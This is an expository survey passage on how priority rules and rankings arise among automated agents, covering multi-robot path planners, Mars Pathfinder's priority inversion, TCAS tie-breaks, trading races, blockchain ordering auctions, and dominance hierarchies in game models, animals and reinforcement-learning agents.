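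The paper also adds two rules that limit what a high priority can do. The first detects when a higher-ranked robot has trapped another in a dead end, and makes the higher-ranked robot back away so the other can get out. The second is for repeated pushing, which happens because PIBT plans only one step ahead. A pushed robot may retreat along the pushing robot's route and block it again at every step. Once one robot has pushed another twice, the next push makes the pushed robot try its possible moves in random order, which gives it a chance to step aside.

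With both rules, the method solved every test problem with up to 100 robots on five standard maps. It also solved every problem with 1,000 robots on a warehouse map, each within three seconds, whereas an earlier version without the rules solved 92%. No one has yet proved that it always succeeds.

Tao and colleagues also tested the new method on three TurtleBot4 robots in a small area with obstacles. Under ordinary PIBT, two of the robots deadlocked after about five seconds and never moved again, while the third reached its goal after 41 seconds. Under the new method, the third robot arrived after 32 seconds and the other two after about 36. The deadlock happened because one robot kept requesting the square occupied by another, which had no room to move away. That can happen even to robots that never need to turn, so the rule about backing away probably accounts for much of the improvement.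 The test used only three robots and one layout.

The planner in *Real-Time Kinodynamic Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (2026), which covers robots with realistic limits on their motion, also changes the ranking. When a group of robots has stood still for too long, the top robot moves to the bottom of the group's ranking and every other robot moves up one place.

Physical robots also run late for reasons no planner can predict. In *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents*, Okumura, Tamura and Défago (2020) therefore do without a common clock. A moving robot occupies both its old square and its new one until it has fully arrived, however long that takes. If two robots request the same free square, the one with the higher priority, including any inherited priority, gets it. Simulations with random delays supported the approach.

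### An order chosen by a neural network

All these rules rank robots by a simple measure, such as time since the last arrival. Han Zheng and colleagues at MIT and the warehouse company Symbotic instead trained a neural network to choose the order (*Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, March 2026).

The network receives the shortest path from each robot's position to its upcoming destinations. It compares different points along each path, and then the positions of different robots at the same moment, which helps it detect where they will get in each other's way. To build the order, it gives every robot a probability of coming first and draws one, then repeats this with the remaining robots for each next place until it has ranked them all.

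In most of the tests, the network produced five priority orders in each round. For each order, an ordinary prioritised planner planned routes for the next 20 steps. The system kept the order with the best score, which depended on the length of the routes and, above all, on how many robots had no route. The robots carried out the first five steps, and then the network produced new orders. During training, the network lost points for robots that were far from their destinations, stood still for a whole round or could not be routed by the planner.

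The researchers used two simulated warehouses. One had the parallel aisles of an Amazon fulfilment centre, with obstacles on 15% of the map. The other resembled a Symbotic warehouse, with obstacles on 57% of the map and narrow cross-aisles where robots easily get stuck. Each run had 80, 100 or 120 robots and lasted 800 steps.

The paper's main result is an average throughput gain of 25% over random orders. The gain was only 3% with 80 robots on the Amazon-style map when both methods could try five orders, but 80% with 120 robots on the Symbotic-style map when each could try only one. MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly* presents the 25% as an advantage over traditional algorithms as well, but the paper's figure covers only the comparison with random orders. The results against other methods were more varied. This table shows the average number of tasks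 that each robot completed:

| Map and number of robots | Learned orders | Random orders | WPPL | Priority-based search | PIBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-style, 80 | 31.8 | 30.9 | 29.7 | 22.1 | 21.2 |
| Amazon-style, 100 | 28.8 | 25.9 | 26.6 | 4.9 | 18.6 |
| Amazon-style, 120 | 25.6 | 21.7 | 23.6 | 3.4 | 16.1 |
| Symbotic-style, 80 | 18.4 | 16.5 | 16.3 | 20.8 | 5.2 |
| Symbotic-style, 100 | 15.4 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 3.7 |
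| Symbotic-style, 120 | 11.3 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

WPPL won a 2023 competition for planning robot traffic. It uses PIBT to make a quick plan and then spends the remaining time improving it. The learned orders beat WPPL by 7–8% on the Amazon-style map and by 12–13% on the Symbotic-style one.

Priority-based search completed 13% more tasks than the learned orders with 80 robots on the Symbotic-style map. It also did slightly better on the Amazon-style map with smaller fleets. Its performance collapsed when the warehouse became crowded, because the search could not finish within the one second every method had to plan each round.

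The learned orders have a smaller advantage when each method uses the fleet size and planning window that suit it best. On the Amazon-style map, robots then completed 3,364 tasks with the learned orders, 6% more than with random orders. On the Symbotic-style map, 100 robots completed 1,740 tasks with the learned orders and 80 robots completed 1,666 with priority-based search, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of the search. A warehouse that can choose how many robots to run might therefore gain much less than 25%, although Zheng told MIT News that even 2% or 3% would matter in a giant warehouse.

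Even with a better priority order, some robots may have no route. With 80 robots on the Symbotic-style map, the chosen order left at least one robot without a route in 83% of rounds when the orders were random, and in 34% when the network produced them. With 120 robots, the figures were 99% and 97%. When this happened, the system made robots wait wherever they would otherwise have collided, which kept them safe but did not guarantee that they would ever reach their destinations.

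To find out what the network had learned, Zheng and colleagues paused a simulation of 100 robots on the Symbotic-style map at three points and drew 100 priority orders at each. As the run went on, the network tended to give higher priority to robots in congested areas. In a second test, they used random orders until a jam began to form, then switched to the network, and throughput recovered. Some robots at the edge of the jam drove away from their destinations, which let robots deeper inside get out through a narrow aisle.

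This explanation for the gain is plausible, but it is based on a close look at only a few moments. An operator could read the current priority order from the system's output and overrule it, but would find no written reason for any robot's place in the order.

A central program has access to all the robots' paths, ranks the robots and sends each one its route. The network learned its ranking policy from experience, but the order is not emergent, because the robots do not negotiate, compete or form habits of yielding. The experiment shows that a trained planner can rank robots usefully, but it is not evidence that robots left to themselves would form a hierarchy.

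The simulated robots also moved in perfect sync and never had to turn. The network can handle rearranged aisles, but not a map of a different size. MIT News, which notes that Symbotic funded the research, describes the system as "still far away from real-world deployment".

### Contests between robots

Robots can also settle conflicts as they arise, without a central planner. Vaughan, Støy and colleagues (2000), in *Go Ahead, Make My Day*, borrowed the idea of aggressive displays from animals. When two robots meet in a passage too narrow for both, the one with the lower "aggression" level backs out. Otherwise, both would act the same way and get stuck. The researchers found that these contests reduced interference between robots, but a fixed hierarchy worked no better than choosing the levels at random.

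This makes sense if the robots are identical and their jobs are equally urgent, because then any of them can yield as long as one does so quickly. A fixed rank would still be less fair.

Zuluaga and Vaughan (2005), in *Reducing Spatial Interference in Robot Teams by Local-Investment Aggression*, made a robot more aggressive the more effort it had already invested in its task, so that the robot that had invested less would back out of a contest. In simulations with six robots in an office-like building, this significantly improved the team's performance over both random contests and no contests, but only under certain conditions.

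None of these contests produces a dominance hierarchy on its own. Random aggression levels produce no consistent winner, and a fixed pecking order produces one only because the designer chose the order. If aggression depends on investment, the same robot may win in one corridor and lose in the next. The method also relies on honest displays, and a delivery firm could program its robots to always act as if they had invested more than other firms' robots.

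### Measuring who waits

Throughput and total travel time are poor measures of how evenly robots share the waiting. A more direct measure is *delay*, which is how much later a robot arrives than it would on an empty map. In the corridor problem that only one order can solve, robot A has no delay, while robot B has a delay of three steps because it arrives at step 4 instead of step 1.

The total delay and the longest delay are both three steps. If A and B had each lost an average of one and a half steps over many trips, the average total would be the same, but the longest average delay would be half as large. It may also help to compare the delay with the length of the trip. Three extra steps made B's journey four times as long as it should have been, but they would hardly matter to a robot crossing a whole warehouse.

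These measures can favour different rules. Planners sometimes put the longest trips first because robots with shorter trips can wait and still finish before the last robot arrives. This helps limit the latest arrival time, but it delays the robots with shorter trips, for which a wait is proportionally longer. In Ma and colleagues' tests, this rule also gave the worst total travel time of all the methods. Putting the shortest trips first gave a much better total but delayed the robots with longer trips.

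The throughput figures from Zheng and colleagues are averages over all the robots in a run. If one robot in a hundred stood still throughout, the average would fall by only about 1%. The total training penalty for standing still is also about the same whether a hundred robots each stall for one round or one robot stalls for a hundred rounds. Favouring robots in congested areas may well help those that have waited longest, but the researchers did not train the network to limit any single robot's wait.

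PIBT does limit it, at least on maps with the necessary loops, but it completed far fewer tasks than the learned system in the same simulations. PIBT looks only one step ahead while the learned system plans 20, so the difference should not all be attributed to fairness. To isolate the effect of fairness, a test would need to use the same planner with and without priorities that grow over time.

Tao and colleagues came closer to such a test when they varied how many times one robot could push another before the pushed robot tried its moves in random order. With 100 robots on the warehouse map, removing the limit made the last robot arrive 36% later than under the best setting, and on an empty map it arrived 29% later. In these cases, protecting a robot from repeated pushing also helped the whole fleet finish sooner. But on a map with scattered obstacles, the last robot arrived about 5% later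 with a limit of one push than with a limit of two, because robots left good routes too readily.

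## Records of automated systems in service

Most of the robot tests took place in simulation, where a bad rule does no real damage. Processors, airliners, stock exchanges and blockchains have used explicit priority rules for years, with money and sometimes lives at stake, and engineers and researchers have documented several of the failures.

### Priority inversion on a processor

A processor that ranks its tasks runs the highest-ranked one that is ready, interrupting a lower one if necessary. This gets harder when tasks share something that only one can safely use at a time, such as a table in memory. A task takes a *lock* on the table before using it, and any other task that needs the table waits until the first releases the lock. In *priority inversion*, a high-priority task has to wait for a lower-priority one, as the control program waits for the logging program in the first section's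 example. A short wait is unavoidable, since a half-finished change could corrupt the data, but the wait can become much longer.

*Priority Inheritance Protocols* (Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky, 1990) explains the problem with three jobs, here called High, Medium and Low. Suppose Low needs the table for 4 milliseconds. High runs for 1 millisecond and then needs the table for 5. Medium needs the processor for 20 milliseconds and never uses the table.

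| Time (ms) | Without priority inheritance | With priority inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low locks the table | Low locks the table |
| 1 | High starts, interrupting Low | High starts, interrupting Low |
| 2 | High needs the table and has to wait, so Low resumes | The same, but Low now has High's priority |
| 3 | Medium starts, interrupting Low | Medium is ready but has to wait |
| 5 | Medium is still running | Low releases the table and High resumes |
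| 10 | Medium is still running | High finishes and Medium starts |
| 23 | Medium finishes and Low resumes | Medium is still running |
| 25 | Low releases the table and High resumes | Medium is still running |
| 30 | High finishes | Medium finishes |

High waits 23 milliseconds for the table without inheritance and 3 with it. Without inheritance the wait has no limit, because more medium-priority jobs could arrive before Low gets another turn. A simpler remedy is to forbid interruptions while a job holds a lock. But then a high-priority job would wait even if it didn't need the table, so this makes sense only for locks held very briefly.

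Sha and colleagues proved that under priority inheritance, a job waits at most once for each lower-priority job to finish with a lock, and at most once for each lock, so with three lower-priority jobs and four locks it faces at most three such delays. These delays can still add up, and inheritance does not prevent deadlock, because two jobs can each hold a lock that the other needs. The paper's stricter *priority ceiling protocol* prevents deadlock and limits each job to one such delay. It lets a job take a new lock only if the job outranks every job that might use any lock that other jobs currently hold.

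The paper has a mistake in its rules for basic inheritance, despite the proofs. Under these rules, a job that releases a lock returns to the priority it had when it took that lock. Suppose Low takes lock A and then lock B, and High starts waiting for A while Low is still using B. When Low releases B, it drops back to low priority even though High is still waiting for A, and Medium can interrupt it again. Later researchers pointed out the error, and a corrected version now has a computer-checked proof.

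### The Mars Pathfinder resets

NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997. According to *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (Jones, 1997), the spacecraft's computer began resetting itself a few days later, soon after it started gathering weather data. Reeves, who led the mission's software team, reports in *What really happened on Mars?* (1997) that the team traced the resets to priority inversion.

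A single processor ran the spacecraft. Eight times a second, a scheduling task set up the next exchange of data with the instruments, and a distribution task passed on the results of the last one. Both had high priority, while the task that handled weather data had much lower priority. Medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task while it held a lock on a list that the distribution task needed, so the distribution task missed its deadline. When the scheduling task next ran, it detected that the distribution task had not finished, treated this as a fault and reset the computer.

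Jones reported that each reset lost data. Reeves says the data already collected survived, but the rest of the day's activities had to wait until the next day.

The engineers ran the same activities repeatedly in the laboratory and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours. They found the cause with a tracing tool they had deliberately left in the flight software. The lock had an option for priority inheritance, but Wind River, the operating system's supplier, had left it off by default to improve performance. The available setting changed every lock of that kind, so the team checked for side effects before sending the fix to Mars.

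The fault could occur only when the spacecraft was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were very busy. Before launch, the team had tested the software at the highest data rates it expected, but the actual rates on Mars were higher. The engineers had seen the problem before landing, but they could not reproduce it and gave it a lower priority than the landing software.

The designers ranked the distribution task well above the weather task, and an operator who read the ranking would have found nothing wrong. The engineers needed a record of which task held which lock, and when, to explain the resets. Explaining failures among software agents that share files or accounts could require a similar record, because a high-priority agent may be waiting for a low-priority one.

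### Breaking ties between aircraft

TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, has been mandatory in US airspace since 1994 for civilian turbine-engined aircraft that carry more than 30 passengers, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The system estimates how soon a nearby aircraft will reach its closest point. If that time falls below a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, and the two aircraft are also too close in height, TCAS II issues the pilots an instruction to change or limit their vertical speed.

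If both aircraft have the system, one must go up and the other down. Each unit works out which direction would give enough separation, preferably without crossing the other aircraft's altitude, and sends its choice to the other unit by radio. Usually one unit detects the threat slightly earlier and chooses first, and the other takes the opposite direction.

Occasionally, both units choose the same direction at the same moment. The aircraft with the higher *Mode S address*, an identification number for its radio transponder, then reverses its choice. If aircraft 5000 and 9000 both choose to climb, aircraft 9000 switches to a descent. Since version 7.0 of the software, the aircraft with the lower address can also reverse its own instruction if the situation changes, but only once per encounter, and the other aircraft must then reverse too.

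An aircraft's address has nothing to do with urgency, fuel or the number of passengers, but it makes a good tie-break. Both crews want to avoid a collision, and it usually matters little which aircraft climbs. No two aircraft should have the same address, so comparing addresses always settles the tie, without a round of bargaining when there may be only seconds left. An aircraft with a low number wins every tie, but it gains only the right to keep its first choice of manoeuvre. The same rule would be unacceptable for landing slots, where the winner saves time and fuel at the loser's expense. The loser also misses out in DPBench, where the lower-numbered philosopher wins ties and the other goes without a fork.

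The tie-break has caused less trouble than the pilots' responses, since the two systems' coordinated instructions can fail if one crew does not follow them. After airlines adopted version 7.0, engineers found encounters in which two aircraft were close in height and both climbing or both descending, and only one pilot followed the instructions. The software did not handle these encounters well, so version 7.1 added new logic for reversing the instructions. Other pilots misunderstood the message "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant to climb or descend more slowly. Some did the opposite, so version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off".

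### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Stock exchanges rank orders by *price-time priority*, meaning the best price goes first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest goes first. Suppose trader A offers 100 shares at £10.00, B then offers 100 at the same price, and C later offers 100 at £9.99. A buyer who wants 150 shares and will pay up to £10.00 gets all 100 of C's and 50 of A's.

Suppose some news makes the shares worth £10.05. The offers at £10.00 are out of date, so fast traders rush to buy the shares while A and B rush to cancel. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so one message has to be first, even if everyone receives the news simultaneously and has identical equipment. Economists call profit from being slightly faster in this way *latency arbitrage*.

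Ordinary market data omit the losers of these races, because a failed attempt to buy or cancel leaves the list of orders unchanged. The UK's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, analysed about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive within a window too short for the second participant to have been reacting to the first, typically about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second) and never more than 500.

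Shares in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK companies, averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. Aquilina and colleagues would have expected fewer than four a day if messages had arrived at random. The most common winning margin was between 5 and 10 microseconds. The average share's races took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about a fifth of trading.

A few firms dominated the races. The top three won about 55% and the top six won 82%, but the same firms also lost often. For FTSE 100 shares, the leading firm sent the first successful message in 21% of races and the first failed one in 18%. The second-place firm won 18% and lost 27%. These figures fit a pecking order less well than a tier of fast firms, which can usually beat outsiders but show no sign of regularly yielding to one another.

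Chance also has a small effect on which message wins. Messages enter the exchange through several parallel gateways, and some are quicker than others at a given moment. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange after the first losing one.

A typical race was worth about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races were worth about £60 million a year in total in the UK and $5 billion worldwide, although the global figure assumes that other markets resemble London's. Much of this money comes from slower traders. Firms outside the top six had posted 58% of the volume that others bought or sold in races, but won only about a fifth of the races. Traders who post offers have to allow for such losses, which makes trading more expensive for everyone. The fast firms spend heavily on microwave links, specialised hardware and sites next to the exchanges to stay slightly ahead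 of each other.

The economists propose collecting orders over a very short interval and matching them in a single auction, so that arriving a few microseconds earlier no longer helps. They estimate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce investors' cost of trading immediately by 17%.

### Bidding for a place in a block

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, adding transactions in batches called blocks. A transaction's position within a block can be worth money. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) studied the Ethereum blockchain, where at the time computers called miners assembled a new block about every 15 seconds. Users offered fees to have their transactions included, and higher fees generally bought an earlier position.

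Suppose a digital token is on sale for 2 ether (Ethereum's currency) on one exchange, and a buyer on another will pay 3 ether for it. A bot can buy and sell the token in a single transaction that cancels itself if either trade fails. The first bot to do so makes 1 ether before fees, and the offer is then gone. Bots therefore compete to go first by offering higher fees, in what Daian and colleagues call *priority gas auctions* ("gas" is Ethereum's measure of computation). In one auction, a bot opened with a fee rate of 25.10. About 1.6 seconds later, a rival bid 25.00, then raised its bid to 28.75 within a twentieth of a second. The first bot almost immediately bid 28.81.

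The researchers found that bots had made at least $6 million from such opportunities. They also warned that miners could profit from the ordering, because a miner chooses the order of transactions in its own block and can collect the fees or take the profitable trade itself. If enough money is at stake, miners might even gain by rewriting earlier blocks. Whoever applies a priority rule may be tempted to change the order for their own benefit, a risk that did not arise with the robot planners in the previous section.

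Ethereum has since changed how it assembles blocks. Specialised firms now bid for the right to choose the contents of the next block.

### A fast lane for sale

Arbitrum is a network built on top of Ethereum, on which a single computer, the *sequencer*, puts transactions in order. It originally used first come, first served, which favors users with fast connections. On 17 April 2025, Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctions a head start for each minute. The sequencer handles the winner's transactions immediately and holds ordinary transactions back for 200 milliseconds. Bids are secret, and bidding closes 15 seconds before the minute begins. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or a minimum of 0.001 ether, whichever is higher.

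The auction was meant to replace the race for speed, reduce failed transactions and earn money for the organisation that governs Arbitrum. Anyone can bid. In *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025) analysed 494,608 auctions up to April 2026 and found 32 winners, three of which won 99.74% of the rounds. These were the trading firms Wintermute and Selini Capital, and Kairos, a service that buys the fast lane and resells access one transaction at a time.

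Two trading firms, Wintermute and Selini, were evenly matched in August 2025. *TimeBoost* (Mamageishvili, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wintermute won 21,237 rounds that month, Selini 20,831 and Kairos 1,180, while all other bidders together won less than 0.1%. As on the London Stock Exchange, a wide gap separated the leaders from everyone else, but neither leader consistently gave way to the other.

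Both firms mainly use the fast lane to exploit price differences between exchanges on Arbitrum and large conventional cryptocurrency exchanges. A firm needs money and fast connections in both places to do this well, so the lane is worth more to these two than to most potential rivals. Messias and Ferreira Torres suggest that better bidding strategies and greater capital explain the concentration, which is plausible, but they did not test this by comparing the firms' resources.

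On 12 February 2026, the two firms largely stopped bidding against each other and began to buy access through Kairos. Öz, Mamageishvili and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Resale in an Ahead-of-Time Auction for Faster Execution*, give each bidder's share of the rounds that received a bid:

| Period in 2026 | Wintermute | Selini | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 February | 45.0% | 53.4% | 1.4% |
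| 12–18 February | 0.0% | 0.2% | 99.6% |
| 18–25 February | 72.7% | 3.6% | 23.7% |
| 25 February–12 March | 11.3% | 9.8% | 78.4% |

On 18 February, Arbitrum raised the minimum price from 0.001 to 0.0075 ether. Only 194 of the roughly 10,000 rounds in the following week received a bid. All three bidders returned when Arbitrum restored the old price, but the two trading firms' median bids were only 0.0027 and 0.0021 ether, while the median for Kairos was 0.0182. With those three bids, Kairos would win and pay 0.0027 ether, about 15% of its own bid. Before the price increase, the winner had typically paid about 63% of its bid.

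Öz and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the shift, and the evidence best fits weaker competition in the auction. The other two were that resale let more firms share each minute, or that it helped firms buy access only when they saw a good opportunity. Either should have increased the lane's total profit, but estimated trading profits stayed broadly similar, the same two firms remained dominant, and Arbitrum's income fell. The researchers did not observe an explicit agreement. They also could not see what the two firms paid Kairos, because those payments took place outside the blockchain, so it is unclear who kept the money that Arbitrum lost.

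The list of auction winners became a poor guide to who had priority. Kairos took over from Wintermute and Selini as the main winner, but most transactions in the fast lane still came from those two firms, which were now using Kairos as an intermediary. An overseer who tracked only the auctions would have concluded that one dominant firm had replaced two.

Arbitrum's overall transaction failure rate fell slightly after Timeboost launched, from 13.83% to 12.61%, but the rate in the fast lane was about 30%. A transaction sent through the fast lane can still fail if someone else has already taken the opportunity. The rate was higher for Kairos, at about 41%, partly because it could send several customers' transactions after the same opportunity without checking whether they conflicted. Timeboost had raised 2,442.84 ether, worth about $7.1 million, by April 2026, most of it while the two trading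 firms were still competing directly.

### Equal rules, unequal participants

Price-time priority and the Timeboost auction apply the same rule to everyone, but they reward speed and money, which participants have in unequal amounts. This can produce tiers, in which firms with similar speeds share the wins and slower firms almost never win. Suppose each firm's reaction time is normally distributed around its average, with a standard deviation of 10 microseconds. If firm A averages 100 microseconds and firm B averages 105, A wins about 64% of their races. If B averages 150, A wins more than 99.9%. This ranking can arise without anyone intending it, and it lasts as long as the difference in speed.

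Auctions can produce a similar pattern. A firm that can earn $20 from a minute in the fast lane will generally outbid one that can earn $10, round after round. Replacing a race with an auction may therefore just change which advantage matters. Timeboost made speed less important, but three bidders still won nearly all the auctions. Aquilina and colleagues propose auctioning shares rather than minutes of priority, so this result may not carry over to stock exchanges.

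Messias and Ferreira Torres suggest capping how many rounds a bidder can win in a given period, or choosing the winner at random from the highest bidders. A firm could easily evade a cap if it could bid under several names, and checking identities would make the auction less open. Shorter rounds might let smaller firms afford an occasional win. None of these changes would stop an intermediary from buying priority on behalf of the same few customers.

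Tiers like these could also form among language-model agents that pay for places in a queue, if some have larger budgets or faster connections. Whether that matters depends on what the winner gains. TCAS permanently ranks aircraft by address, and no airline has reason to object. Winning a stock-market race, however, takes money from someone else.

These four systems provide little evidence about agents that can argue over priority. A task on Pathfinder could not request that another finish sooner, and TCAS units cannot exchange reasons why one aircraft should go first. Trading bots respond to each other's bids, but they follow strategies their owners design and do not reconsider their goals. In the February 2026 switch to Kairos, both leading firms changed strategy on the same day, but the auction records do not show whether people or programs made that decision, or whether the two firms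 discussed it.

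## Ranks that emerge in models and learning agents

Differences in speed or money are enough to explain why a few firms won most of the races on the London Stock Exchange and most of the auctions on Arbitrum. In simulations, agents often form ranks even when they are identical. To study how this happens, researchers have used mathematical models, groups of animals, and programs that learn by trial and error.

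### The game of Chicken

Suppose two delivery robots keep meeting at a doorway that only one can pass through at a time. Each decides, at the same moment as the other, whether to insist on going first or to yield. If both insist, they crash. Game theorists call this kind of conflict *Chicken*, after the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. They call insisting "hawk" and yielding "dove". Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used these payoffs:

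| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0 each | A gets −2, B gets 5 |
| A insists | A gets 5, B gets −2 | −10 each |

If the robots remember nothing and cannot tell who they are facing, each can only choose how often to insist. Suppose B insists with probability *p*. On average, A gets −2*p* by yielding and 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* by insisting. These are equal when *p* = 5/13, or about 38%. If both robots insist that often, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour. But they crash in about 15% of their meetings, and each loses about 0.77 per meeting on average.

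A settled rank prevents the crashes. If A always insists and B always yields, A gets 5 and B gets −2. B would do better in A's place, but if B also insisted, it would get −10. Taking turns also prevents crashes.

| Average payoff per meeting | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mixing | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| A always goes first | 5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| Turn-taking | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A settled rank raises the average but leaves B worse off than mixing does. Turn-taking raises the average just as much and benefits both robots, but they need some way to know whose turn it is, such as a memory of their last meeting.

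A rank can last even if the higher-ranked agent often backs down. B does better by yielding as long as A insists in more than 5/13 of their meetings, so A could back down in half of them without giving B a reason to challenge it.

In larger groups, most agents gain from a ranking. Suppose six agents have a strict order and meet in random pairs. The agent second from the bottom outranks only one of the other five, so it averages (5 − 2 × 4)/5 = −0.6 per meeting. This is slightly better than the −0.77 it would average if everyone mixed, so only the bottom agent would prefer mixing.

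### When winning makes winning likelier

The game shows why a rank can last once it exists, but not how identical agents come to have different ranks. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg proposed in *Phase diagram of a model of self-organizing hierarchies* (1995) that each win makes an agent more likely to win again, so small differences from early luck grow.

In the version that Lacasa and Luque, in *Bonabeau hierarchy models revisited*, analyse, every agent *i* has a status *h<sub>i</sub>*, which starts at zero. The agents wander over a grid and fight when they meet. Agent *i* beats agent *j* with probability

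$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta (h_i - h_j)}}$$

where *η* determines how much status matters. The winner's status rises by 1 and the loser's falls by *F*, which is at least 1. At the end of each time step, every agent's status shrinks towards zero by a fraction *μ*, because the effects of old fights fade.

The first fight is a coin toss. If *η* and *F* are both 1, the winner then has a status of 1 and the loser −1, so the winner would have an 88% chance of winning an immediate rematch. If they do not meet again for a long time, their statuses fade and the next fight is almost a coin toss again. What happens in the long run therefore depends on how often agents fight. Lacasa and Luque simplify the model by ignoring the agents' positions and giving each agent a probability *ρ* of a fight in each time step. In a large group, equality is stable only if *ρ* is below

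$$\rho_c = \frac{4\mu}{\eta(1-\mu)(1+F)}$$

Ranks therefore form more easily when fights are frequent, memories are long, or a loss costs a lot of status.

With only two agents, the threshold is half as high, or about 0.11 if *μ* is 0.1 and *η* and *F* are 1. While the lead is small, each time step multiplies it by about (1 − *μ*)(1 + *ρη*). If *ρ*, the chance of a fight, is 0.05, this factor is 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so the lead dies away. If *ρ* is 0.2, the factor is 1.08, so the lead grows by 8% per step. It levels off once the higher-status agent wins about 97% of their fights.

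Researchers have disagreed about whether the threshold is real. *Phase transition in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al* reports that the sharp threshold in the original simulations was an artefact, and recovers one by making status matter more as the group becomes more unequal. Lacasa and Luque, by contrast, found a genuine threshold in the original model if status fades as described above. In the altered model, they found that a group that starts out equal stays equal however often its members fight, and ranks appear only if the simulation starts with enough inequality. It is therefore fairly certain that the model has a threshold, but its position depends on details that would be hard to measure in a real group.

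The same conditions can also produce different hierarchies. *A piecewise linear model of self-organized hierarchy formation* (Miyaguchi, Miki and Hamada, 2020) studied a simplified version with 32 agents. The agents settled into two or three levels, depending on small initial differences and chance. At one setting, the upper of two levels could stably hold either 8 or 12 agents. Snowballing can therefore produce tiers, like those among the trading firms, instead of a separate rank for each agent.

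Agents in this model do not need to recognise each other, because a win over one opponent raises an agent's chances against all the others. But something has to carry the advantage from one contest to the next, so programs that start every contest afresh would not build one up. Software agents could carry it over through learning, a reputation, or resources won earlier.

### Fish, hens and mice

A pecking order might simply reflect differences in size or temperament between animals. *Individual differences versus social dynamics in the formation of animal dominance hierarchies* (Chase, Tovey and colleagues, 2002) tested this with cichlid fish. Groups of four fish formed a hierarchy, spent two weeks apart (long enough to forget each other), and then met again. If the fish's own attributes determined their ranks, the same order should have returned.

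*The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (Chase and Lindquist, 2016) reports that 73% of the groups of four fish formed a different order the second time. If the second order had been random, about 96% would have done so, because only one of the 24 possible orders matches the first. The fish's attributes therefore influenced the order but did not fully determine it.

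Dominance within a pair was much less consistent when other fish were present. When two fish met alone twice, the same one dominated both times in 94% of pairs. In groups of four, the same fish dominated in only 75% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An observer who tested each pair separately would have been quite confident in predictions about the group's order that were often wrong.

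Chase and colleagues concluded that social interaction is necessary to explain why so many groups form *linear* hierarchies, which are strict rankings without cycles. In a cycle, A dominates B, B dominates C, and C dominates A. If a coin toss decided which animal dominated in each pair, a group of *n* animals would form a linear hierarchy with probability

$$\frac{n!}{2^{n(n-1)/2}}$$

This is 37.5% for four animals and only about 2% for six.

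Some of the animal evidence does not fit the snowball model well. In another cichlid species, fish that had lost a fight lost 87% of their next contests when they met one opponent alone, but only 59% in groups of four, which was not significantly different from chance. Chase and Lindquist also report that three prominent models based on winning and losing fit the behaviour of hens poorly. They propose instead that groups quickly get rid of cycles. For example, if C attacks A and creates a cycle, one of the three animals soon reverses its behaviour towards another. In their simulations, this produced hierarchies that were usually but not always linear, as in real hens. About half of 14 groups of four hens had a non-linear hierarchy at some point during 12 hours of observation, although a summary of the quieter periods would show a stable ranking.

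Species also differ. *Behavioural and neural correlates of social hierarchy formation in a sex-changing fish* found that larger fish generally ranked higher, which left less of the ranking to be explained by social interaction. In male mice, new ranks can be very stable. In *Rapid changes in plasma corticosterone and medial amygdala transcriptome profiles*, researchers regrouped mice by their previous rank, so that, for instance, former top males had to live together. In all 24 groups followed for a day, the male on top after 70 minutes was still on top the next day.

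### Hierarchies among learning agents

Rachum and colleagues tested whether ranks would also emerge among agents that learn. They trained 300 separate populations of six agents with PPO, a standard algorithm for *reinforcement learning*, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. In each episode, the agents played Chicken once in random pairs, with the payoffs given above. Every agent had its own neural network, whose only input was the opponent's number. The agents got no reward for having a high rank.

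Agent A counted as dominant over agent B if A's rate of insisting against B was more than 55 percentage points higher than B's rate against A. In the four populations shown in detail, one agent in every pair came to dominate the other. An agent that dominated three of its five opponents insisted in roughly 60% of its games.

The 300 populations produced 248 distinct hierarchies, only 17 of which contained cycles. Six agents make 15 pairs, so there are 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 possible patterns of dominance, and only 720 of them are strict rankings, with no cycles. If coin tosses had decided each pair, about 98% of populations would have had cycles. The agents clearly learned something that favours a linear order.

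But which agent got which rank looks arbitrary. Drawing 300 strict rankings at random from the 720 possible ones would yield about 245 distinct rankings on average, close to the 248 observed. No hierarchy appeared in more than three populations, which is also consistent with chance. This is the clearest evidence so far that agents can form a hierarchy without a ranking rule or any difference in ability.

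The agents could have shared the wins much more evenly. In 2,640 of the possible patterns, every agent dominates either two or three of the others and averages 0.8 or 2.2 per meeting. These patterns outnumber strict rankings by more than three to one, but they all contain cycles, and few of the populations' hierarchies contained any.

A likely reason is that each agent used one network for all its opponents. An agent that learned to insist against one opponent may have become more likely to insist against the rest, much as in the snowball model. Rachum and colleagues did not test this. If this explanation is right, giving each agent a separate network for each opponent should make cycles much more common.

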